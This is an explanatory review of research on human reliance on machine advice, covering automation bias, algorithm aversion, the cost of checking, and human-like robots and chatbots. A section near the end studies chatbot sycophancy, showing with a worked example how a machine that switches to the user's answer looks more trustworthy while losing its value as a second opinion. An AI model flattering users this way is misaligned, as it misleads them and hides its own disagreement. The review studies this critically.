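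The source of the advice may matter less than the advice itself. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement.

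### Was it sensible to follow?

Participants in these experiments had good reasons to expect right answers. Nobody had told them about the errors, and in the experience of people who use chatbots, they are usually right about such things. Hidden instructions caused GPT-4o's errors in the puzzles. Marcoccia and colleagues also put their film questions to three leading chatbots, which all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. Someone used to those chatbots would reasonably have expected the one in the experiment to answer correctly. Fok and Weld judge reliance by what a person could know beforehand, and by that standard much of this following was appropriate.

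Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational. But Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that, because the advice in their study was usually wrong, the loss of "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe about the tool, and the participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong.

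The researchers' own results provide a better argument against the participants. Those who were paid for accuracy asked the chatbot less often and got more answers right. If people had really thought the chatbot was their best source, the money should have made them use it at least as much. The paid participants may have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but then payment should also have helped people without AI, and in two of the three experiments it did not. It seems more likely that some people had knowledge of their own, or doubts about the advice, and did not bother to act on them until money was involved.

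Shaw and Nave's feedback condition tests the defence more directly, because anyone who followed a wrong answer learned at once that it was wrong, and so could find out that the assistant was unreliable. If people had followed the assistant only because they believed it was accurate, they should have stopped fairly soon, but they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

The 57.7% figure is not as bad as it looks, because it includes wrong answers that people saw before they had any feedback about the assistant. Each person had only six puzzles with the assistant, and it was wrong on about three of them. Suppose people consulted it on all three and followed the first wrong answer at the usual rate of 80%. They would then have had to follow the other two only about 47% of the time to produce the overall average. Some of those people would also have reached the same tempting answer alone.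 And since the same participants received both money and feedback, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning about the assistant and how much from trying harder.

A newer trial supports the view that missing information is part of the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

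The defence explains much of why people follow wrong advice, but probably not all of it. It is weakest for the puzzles, because anyone could check those answers with a little arithmetic. But checking is worth the effort only if it catches errors often enough, and people who expect a chatbot to be right will expect to find very few.

### From planted errors to ordinary use

Researchers who study how people respond to wrong advice have to supply a lot of it. The assistant was wrong on half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and on nearly all of the film questions. The rate at which people follow wrong answers is therefore very different from the rate at which chatbots mislead them. Calculating the second rate requires multiplying the first by how often the chatbot is wrong, then excluding the cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway.

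Suppose an assistant gave wrong answers to 5% of such puzzles and people responded to it as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. In 1,000 consultations, it would be wrong 50 times. People would follow about 40 of those wrong answers and lose about 14 right answers by doing so. In the other 950 consultations, they would gain about 440 right answers that they would not have found alone. Overall, they would have about 425 more right answers than if they had worked alone, even though the same habit looks reckless when the assistant is wrong half the time.

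This calculation assumes that people treat rare errors as they treated common ones, which nobody has shown. Rare errors might get through more easily because users have less reason to look for them. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right. The kind of error also matters. Shaw and Nave's assistant always gave the wrong answer that people find most tempting, and a chatbot's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. People outside the laboratory may also have much more to lose than 10 cents, and they can consult other sources, which Shaw and Nave asked their online participants not to do.

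Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to ordinary conditions because they planted no errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o models listened in and suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw the suggestions only in some, chosen at random.

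When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. About two-thirds of the matches would have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be chance in a study of this size. Across all consultations, doctors who saw the suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for doctors who did not. Cusacovich and colleagues selected difficult cases and barred other diagnostic aids, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a normal practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

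## Why do people follow some machine advice unchecked and refuse other advice?

People follow some machine advice without checking it, which is often sensible when the machine is good. Yet they also turn down advice from machines that are more accurate than they are. Both tendencies have several causes, and the simplest is that checking takes time and effort.

### What a check costs and what it saves

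Suppose a machine is right with probability p, a check catches a wrong answer with probability d, and a wrong answer that gets through costs the user L. A check saves something only when the machine is wrong and the check reveals it, so checking pays when

cost of a check < (1 − p) × d × L

In an invented example, a check catches half of all errors (d = 0.5), and each error that gets through adds 100 minutes of work (L = 100).

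| Accuracy of the machine (p) | Checking pays if it takes less than |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 minutes |
| 0.90 | 5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.5 minutes |

Checking a machine's advice becomes less useful as the machine becomes more reliable, although each error does as much damage as before. A more reliable machine can therefore lead to more errors getting through. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and catches half the errors, and each missed error wastes 100 minutes. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the user should check everything, and 50 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers get through. If the machine improves to 94%, checking takes more time than it saves, so the user stops checking and all 60 errors get through. The user still loses less time, 6,000 minutes to errors instead of 9,000 to errors and checks together. But someone who is harmed by the errors and doesn't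 do the checking, such as a patient, is worse off than before.

Few people do this calculation, and nobody who uses an opaque system knows p or d exactly. People act on rough estimates, which can be far off. With the figures above, someone who thinks a chatbot is right 99% of the time has no reason to spend even a minute checking its answer. If it is actually right half the time, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a check of up to 25 minutes would be worthwhile. Explanations might make checks quicker if they show users where to look.

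### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes people using a machine's signals as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. This leads to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, where someone follows the machine's recommendation despite contradictory information.

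Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, tested whether the machine itself causes people to make errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, the team's report on the work, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, so the harm came from the events where it failed. Because both groups faced the same events, the report concludes that people missed events because they had the aid, not because they were generally complacent.

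The effort of checking explains some of this. A pilot can avoid a commission error by checking one recommendation against the instruments, but avoiding an omission error requires watching the instruments all the time, because nothing signals that a check is due. That may be why, in another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

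When professional pilots flew similar scenarios, Mosier and colleagues found that they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. The effort of checking cannot fully explain the pilots' behavior, because a pilot who believes the instruments confirmed a warning has not skipped a check to save effort. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

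An omission error doesn't prove that someone trusted the machine too much. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors and so about the remedy. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software failed to mark may have trusted the software, but the marks may also have drawn the radiologist's attention elsewhere, or the tumour may have been too faint to see.

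### Are some people more trusting?

A widely used model by Hoff and Bashir (2015) divides trust in automation into three layers. Zhang and colleagues summarize dispositional trust as a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, influenced by culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about a system or experienced with it.

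Whether people follow a machine's advice seems to depend more on their opinion of that machine than on their general disposition. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a program that was wrong on half of them. Trust in this program predicted how participants used the advice, but general trust in AI and attitudes to risk did not. Shaw and Nave, however, did find a link with general trust in AI. Haduong and Smith's result is also weakened because they asked about trust in the program after the task, as Shaw and Nave did.

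Age and gender also seem to matter little. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from experiments that compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human in the same role. Neither age nor gender made a systematic difference, although people in English-speaking countries were somewhat more accepting of AI. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the analysis used only each study's average age and share of women, and so would miss differences between people within a study.

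### Pressure and workload

The evidence that people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry is weak, though the idea is plausible. Haduong and Smith had each participant judge reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per right answer. For some reviews, participants also lost 80 cents per wrong answer, and for others they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. With the time limit, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of their usual 30, although 30 would have been fast enough, and their accuracy fell. One participant admitted to going along with the AI in the timed cases.

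Under time pressure, participants who saw explanations with the advice also became worse, on average, at telling good advice from bad. But time pressure did not significantly predict either relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. The experiment therefore shows that hurried people make more mistakes, but it doesn't clearly show that they defer more to the AI. A 30-second limit didn't make Shaw and Nave's participants follow more wrong answers either.

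The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall performance hardly changed. Money combined with feedback had worked much better in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The difference may lie in d, the chance that a check catches an error. People can catch a wrong answer to a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, but they do barely better than chance when judging hotel reviews. A penalty raises the loss from an error, but people still have little reason to check if they can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one.

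A heavy workload can also lead people to ignore a machine. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the system gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the tracking task. Responding to an alarm takes attention away from flying, so a busy pilot has good reason to ignore a system that often gives false alarms, but may then ignore a real one too.

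### Expecting the machine to be right

Many people initially trust a machine's advice more than another person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing advice that the weight was 163 pounds. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people. A 45% move would take a guess of 143 pounds to 152. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much a stranger would like a possible date (38% against 26%).

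Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation, but people who have it can still make too little use of a machine's advice. In a later experiment, participants had more confidence in an algorithm's estimate than in a human's, but not complete confidence, rating the algorithm's 3.76 out of 5 and the human's 2.69. The advised weight was within a pound of the true weight, yet people moved their own estimates less than halfway towards it. Another group, told that the algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates, moved only 34% of the way, although the combined estimate was so much better than one person's guess that they should have adopted it outright.

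People might also defer to a machine because it seems to have authority, regardless of how accurate they think it is. The closest evidence comes from two experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues, as summarized by Logg and colleagues. People agreed more with an argument about a logic problem if they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human, even after seeing the system make a mistake. They may have been deferring to authority, or they may have reasonably thought that a system that sometimes errs is still better at logic than most humans. The sign on Robinette's evacuation robot could likewise have suggested either authority or accuracy.

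### After a run of right answers

A good record is a better reason to trust a machine than a label is, but a short record is weak evidence. A machine that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of giving ten right answers in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance. Someone who has seen ten right answers therefore can't be sure which machine they are using. In the earlier illustration, a check is worth 5 minutes with the first machine and half a minute with the second.

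People may also mistake agreement for accuracy. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants said they started to rely on the AI once they saw that its first few answers matched their own. They couldn't tell whether those answers were right, because the researchers gave no feedback after two practice reviews. The agreement was weak evidence of accuracy, since both the participants and the AI were close to guessing. The AI was wrong half the time, so about one participant in eight would have agreed with it on the first three reviews by chance.

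Remarks from ten people out of 302 are weak evidence that a run of apparent successes makes people defer to a machine out of habit. The radiologists in Dratsch's study also saw such a run, but there was no comparison group that didn't see one, so its effect is unknown. It's also hard to tell habit from learning, because someone who has seen a machine succeed has a reason to check it less. A clearer test would be to make the machine visibly worse after a good run and see whether people keep following it.

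### Refusing a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 people to find out how people react to seeing a machine make mistakes. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how the model's forecasts compared with the real outcomes in 10 or 15 cases, some saw this for the human's forecasts, some for both and some for neither.

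Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for a human forecaster over a better model. The model did better than the humans in all five of their experiments, and in the airline task the humans' errors were almost twice as large. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing a human's errors did not make people less likely to choose the human in the same way.

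Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but in the student task its forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average, only slightly better than the 25 or so that would result from predicting the 50th percentile for every student. The participants' own forecasts in the first experiment were worse than both, missing by about 27. Their mistake was to forgive the model's errors less readily than their own. They had less reason to lose confidence in the airline task, where the model missed by only about 4 places out of 50 and they missed by more than 8.

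Participants may have been reluctant partly because they had to commit to one forecaster before making the forecasts that counted. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), a follow-up, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms as a sign that the problem extends beyond the laboratory. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms were the reason, since firms that use them may be better run in other ways.

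### When people prefer the machine and when they prefer a human

People seem to start out fairly well disposed to algorithms and to turn against them when they see errors. This could explain why some experiments found algorithm appreciation and others found algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues, who found appreciation, tested people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, which found aversion, participants who had not seen the model make mistakes tended to prefer it or had no clear preference.

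Whether people see a machine's errors may also help explain why they follow chatbots so readily. A numerical forecast is almost never exactly right, so participants who saw the outcomes saw the model miss repeatedly. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets an answer that sounds right, and may never find out if it is wrong. But visible errors don't always put people off. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants kept following wrong answers despite feedback.

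Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on the alternative. In a study by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment.

Experts seem especially reluctant to take advice, whether it comes from machines or people. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 laypeople who took part online. Both groups made a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the laypeople, who gave it more weight. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, experienced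 radiologists did better than beginners when the software was wrong. Discounting advice protects experts from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. Neither result shows that experts are better at telling good advice from bad.

People's preference for AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than humans and did not think the task called for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), for example, people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but are more resistant to it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

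People predictably prefer the adviser they consider more capable, but the condition about personal treatment implies that they may refuse a machine even when they believe it is better. Logg and colleagues' dating experiment need not contradict this, although participants gave more weight to the algorithm even when predicting attraction. The human advice came from 48 other people who did not know the person being judged. The participants were also making predictions about a stranger, so they did not have to worry that a machine would overlook what was special about their own case.

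Li and colleagues found that people slightly preferred humans to AI on average, by 0.15 standard deviations. With a difference that small, if one person rated an AI and another rated a human in the same role, the AI would get the lower rating about 54% of the time. Individual results ranged from a strong preference for humans to a strong preference for AI. People were less accepting of AI in moral decisions and in tasks involving sensitive personal data, and more accepting when they could earn extra for doing well. Acceptance has also risen over the years.

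Neither meta-analysis measured whether people were right to accept or refuse advice, so we can't tell from them how much of the acceptance was overreliance. Li and colleagues also found that people more readily accept AI that gives advice than AI that acts by itself. But someone who adopts every recommendation without checking it has in effect let the machine decide, so the distinction matters less than it seems to.

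## Does human-likeness make people accept and follow a machine?

People will follow a machine that doesn't resemble a person at all. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot in the smoke-filled hallway, which was clearly not human, and Logg and colleagues' participants gave extra weight to an algorithm they never saw. Many designers give robots faces, and give chatbots names and a friendly manner, hoping people will trust them more. People tend to like such machines better and say they trust them more. It is much less clear whether people also follow more of these machines' advice, because few researchers have checked.

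Human-likeness is a property of the machine, such as having a face, a voice or an emotional way of speaking, whereas anthropomorphism is when users attribute feelings or intentions to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that either can occur without the other. A user can talk to a robot with painted eyes without thinking that it sees anything. When the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, viewers described a chase, fear and an escape.

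### Liking, using, trusting and following

Studies of human-likeness measure at least four outcomes, and summaries often merge them:

- liking, or how pleasant people find the machine
- willingness to use it, or to use it again
- stated trust
- following its advice

A driver may enjoy a satellite navigation system's cheerful voice but ignore its routes, or take every turn it suggests despite finding the voice irritating.

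*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes two experiments that show why the difference between accepting a machine and following its advice matters. In the first, Salem and colleagues (2013) had a humanoid robot either speak only or speak and gesture. People liked the gesturing robot more, found it more human-like and were more willing to interact with it again, even when its gestures only partly matched its words. The experiment did not test whether people would act on the robot's advice.

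In the second experiment, by Kulms and Kopp (2019), people did tasks with advice from an artificial agent. They said they trusted the agent more when it seemed more human-like, but its human-likeness did not affect how much of its advice they took. That depended mainly on how good the advice was.

People can also be reluctant to use a machine even when they value its performance. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 effect sizes on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff, and found that customers were sceptical of the machines but still valued their performance.

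### Why resemblance might raise trust

The oldest explanation comes from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who argued in the 1990s that people treat computers as social actors. Small cues, such as polite wording or taking turns in a conversation, trigger lifelong habits of dealing with other people. In related experiments, people were polite to computers, returned favours to them and applied gender stereotypes to them based on their voices. People can respond this way out of habit without believing that the computer has a mind, much as they flinch at a film. If trusting a courteous speaker is one of these habits, people would also tend to trust a courteous machine.

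A second explanation does depend on what people believe. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite this and similar results, and note that such cues are unrelated to how well a car drives. The explanation is that the cues lead people to attribute a mind to the car, and a car with a mind seems better able to watch the road and plan ahead.

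If people respond socially to a machine out of habit, whatever they believe about it, they should still do so when told it is an AI, but they might stop if their response depends on believing it has a mind. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 people in total. Participants went through a written version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly, with replies that either people or a language model had prepared in advance. In emotionally engaging conversations, the model's replies made participants feel closer to their partner than the human replies did, but only when the researchers labelled the model's replies as human.

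So the words alone didn't produce the advantage, which counts against a purely automatic response, at least for closeness, though part of the response may still be automatic. Freire and colleagues argue that people may react to a program as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program, because until recently only people could hold a long conversation with fitting replies. They compare this to seeing a face in a cloud. An older name for it is the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose quite superficial replies led users to believe it understood them.

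The third explanation is that people may forgive a machine's mistakes somewhat more readily if it seems a little human. De Visser and colleagues (2016) found that people are slower to lower their trust in a human-like agent when they see it err. This fits with Dietvorst's finding that people forgive a human forecaster's errors more readily than a model's.

Slower loss of trust can be useful if people would otherwise abandon a good machine after one error. But an error is equally strong evidence of unreliability whatever the machine looks or sounds like. A machine that is right 90% of the time is ten times as likely to make an error as one that is right 99% of the time, with or without a pleasant voice. If people lose less trust in a machine with a pleasant voice than in one without it after the same error, they are adjusting their trust by the wrong amount for at least one of them.

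### What human-like robots gain

Roesler and colleagues (2021) pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies of human-like design in robots and found a medium benefit overall. By the usual convention, that means about half a standard deviation, so a person rating a human-like robot would give a higher rating than another person rating a plainer one about 64% of the time. But they found no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

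The lack of improvement in task performance is the result closest to a measure of reliance, but it is hard to interpret. If people had followed human-like robots more, and the robots knew better than they did, performance should have improved. If the robots were no better than the people, following them more would not have helped. The result therefore doesn't settle whether people followed human-like robots more often, but it does suggest that designers shouldn't expect a face to make people work better with a robot.

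Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, examined individual social cues in two meta-analyses. Overall, the cues had small effects on trust and on how much the robot felt like a real social partner. Faces and movement had larger effects than other cues.

Some of the correlations cited to link human-likeness with trust are also weaker evidence than they look. In an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), participants took a timed maths quiz with hints from one of four robots, either in person or virtually. One robot was always correct, while the others admitted mistakes, blamed the user or behaved indifferently. People who saw the robot as more human-like also trusted it more, but both measures came from questionnaires, and the influence could run in either direction. Someone who has just had useful help from a robot may then see it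 as more human-like.

Appearance can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. Alipour and colleagues cite a review by Rheu and colleagues (2021) that found several studies in which people trusted conversational agents more when they looked attractive and human-like, regardless of the agents' expertise or reliability. Such trust could still be harmless if people did not act on it, as Kulms and Kopp's participants apparently did not.

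### The uncanny valley

Making a robot more human-like may not always raise trust. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that it might backfire. He drew a graph of how people's affinity for a robot changes with its human-likeness. In his graph, affinity rises from industrial arms to friendly humanoids, then drops sharply shortly before full likeness because people find an almost human robot eerie. This dip is called the uncanny valley, and affinity rises again once the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

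Mori's graph was a hypothesis, and testing it takes more than showing that some robots are creepy. Zombies and corpses, which Mori used as examples, may disturb people because they suggest death, not because they are nearly human. Comparing two robots is not enough either. If people like an 80% human-like robot less than a 40% human-like one, the result fits both a valley and a steady decline.

Alipour and colleagues draw stricter requirements from earlier methodological work. A study needs at least three degrees of human-likeness (one group of researchers asks for five) and separate ratings of how human each one looks. It also has to measure eeriness itself and find a dip, not just a slope, in the upper half of the human-likeness range. A study by Mathur and Reichling (2015) met all the core criteria, but many others did not, and Alipour and colleagues describe the evidence that the uncanny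 valley exists as mixed.

The uncanny valley reduces trust only if near-human looks make people uneasy and that unease makes them trust the machine less. Several studies that set out to test whether unease lowers trust did not consistently find the unease. Kühne and colleagues (2020), using voices, and Seymour and colleagues (2021), using realistic avatars in virtual reality, found that the most human-like versions did not consistently seem eerie or lower trust.

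Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that eeriness undermined trust, while others found no significant effect. The reviewers suggest that the effect may depend on the kind of agent, whether its looks match its voice and behaviour, and how people interact with it. But most of the studies used still images or hypothetical situations, and most measured trust by asking participants about it, which is very different from observing a decision under risk. Someone who finds a photograph of an android unpleasant might well follow the same android to a fire exit.

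Human-likeness could also lower trust without eeriness, because people may expect a very human-like robot to behave like a person and lose trust when it can't. De Graaf and Malle (2017) describe this kind of mismatch. Timing could help separate the two explanations, since a face can be eerie at first sight but a robot can disappoint people only after they have used it. Studies that use still images can't separate them, because participants never use the robot.

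### When a robot apologizes

Robot builders have tried to repair trust by having robots apologize for their mistakes, as people do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on building-site work. In one task, participants built a small wall from foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch the bricks they were missing. In the other, they sent it to count the bricks left in a storage area and used its count to complete a form.

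When the robot succeeded, it looked glad and gave a brief confirmation. When it failed, it looked sad, apologized and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire at several points, and the researchers recorded whether they would give the robot the job again. Trust rose after a success and fell sharply after a failure. After the apology, trust regained 44% of the loss in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

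It is unclear how much of that gain the apology caused. Because it came as part of the sequence of events, some of the recovery may have come from people calming down or answering the same questions again. The study had 30 participants, so the differences Naderi and colleagues report between age groups are also tentative.

People mostly recovered trust in how the robot communicated and interacted. Their trust in its competence recovered only in part, and their view of its autonomy changed least. This response is roughly sensible, since a robot that apologizes has at least shown that it can detect and report a failure.

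A person deciding whether to send the robot again makes a single decision, and goodwill earned through politeness can sway it. In Robinette and Wagner's evacuation simulations, the apology that worked came just as people were about to choose an exit, when goodwill could do the most harm. But an apology that included a reason ("I counted only the front row") could help people judge when the robot would fail again.

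### Warm chatbots and competent chatbots

A chatbot has no face, so its human-likeness lies mostly in its manner. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, examined which aspects of manner matter. They recruited 115 people, mostly students, who knew they were talking to an AI. Each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

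For about half of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth (how friendly it was) and competence (how capable and coherent it was) to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second exchange. The table shows how much the average rating changed when each quality went from minimal to maximal.

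| Quality varied | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human without significantly raising trust. The warmth and competence group rated the chatbot as more human-like when they talked about relationships or healthy living (4.09 on average) than when they talked about biology or history (3.32), but they trusted it no more. These results would be hard to explain if seeming human were itself a strong cause of trust.

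Warmth raised trust a little, perhaps partly because it made the chatbot seem more competent. Participants rated the warmest version 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, although the instructions for competence were the same. People judge each other in a similar way, letting one good quality raise their opinion of the others. Treating warmth as a sign of competence is a mistake when deciding whether to believe a chatbot about history, though the mistake was small in this experiment.

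Most of the gains came from the step between minimal and medium. Going from medium to maximal warmth did not significantly increase trust, and the same step in competence added only 0.34 points. So the experiment is stronger evidence that people dislike a cold or incoherent chatbot than that extra friendliness increases their trust. It also measured only ratings, and nobody had to act on an answer. The analysis compares levels of apparent competence without scoring whether the answers were true, so a fluent chatbot that gave wrong answers might have received the same 2.31 points.

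Research on health chatbots has a similar gap. A meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* by Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of chatbots with features such as empathy, humour and small talk. These features raised users' evaluations by 0.45 standard deviations, about as much as human-like design does for robots. Too few of the studies tracked users' health to show much about how the features affected it.

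### Flattery

Warmth is different from flattery, since a kind doctor can still tell patients they are wrong. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever its user already thinks, and they worry that attempts to make chatbots pleasant will encourage it.

Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth made their chatbot seem more human on average, with no significant evidence that this effect depended on how competent the chatbot was. These results give little support to their claim that the friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human. They also say that this chatbot caused more frustration, and suggest that people might see such a chatbot as superficially agreeable. But the experiment never varied whether the chatbot agreed with people, so it can't show how they would rate one that did.

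The example of 100 yes-or-no questions from the first part of this reference illustrates the possible harm. The person alone gets 70 right, the machine gets 80, and they disagree on 38. Suppose the person types in their answer first, and the machine switches to that answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of which answer is right.

| | Honest machine | Flattering machine |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which person and machine agree | 62 | 81 |
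| Machine's right answers | 80 | 75 |
| Person's best possible score with its help | 94 | 82 |

The machine's accuracy falls by only 5 points, because some of the answers it changes were wrong. Most of the damage is to its usefulness as a second opinion. The honest machine could have corrected the person on 24 questions, but the flattering one does not contradict them on 12 of those. Being more careful doesn't help the user, because no disagreement appears that might prompt a check.

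Meanwhile, the machine looks better to the user because it now agrees with them on 81 questions instead of 62. Some of Haduong and Smith's participants said they began to rely on their program because it agreed with them early on. A user who takes agreement for accuracy would trust the flattering machine more than the honest one. The 50% in this example is invented, and how far real chatbots behave like this depends on how their developers train them. But the example shows why user ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem.

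### Which kind of mind makes advice persuasive?

Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 American adults what mental capacities they thought ChatGPT had and, in a separate task, measured how often they followed advice presented as ChatGPT's. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw the advice and could change their choice. The advice came from people who had answered the questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

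The advice contradicted participants on about 15 of the 40 questions, and they switched on about 9 of those. Switching hardly changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was no better than their own first answers. They switched as often in the second half as in the first, but they may not have been careless, since the researchers never told them which answers were right.

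Participants' ratings of ChatGPT's mind fell into two groups, intelligence (items such as memory, knowing and planning) and experience (items such as happiness, fear and guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found much the same split in a survey of 529 people, who rated ChatGPT as a better thinker than infants, animals and robots, but as having less experience than anything except robots.

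People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. Those who rated it ten points higher on the intelligence scale switched to its advice in about 3 more of every 100 disagreements. People who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less of its advice.

The researchers mainly wanted to test a common worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will believe whatever it tells them. A little over half of the participants thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious to some degree, but they were no more likely than the others to take its advice. The researchers calculated that the data were about 50 times as probable if there was no link as if there was a positive one. Participants' questionnaire answers again differed from their decisions, because those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation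 of 0.25).

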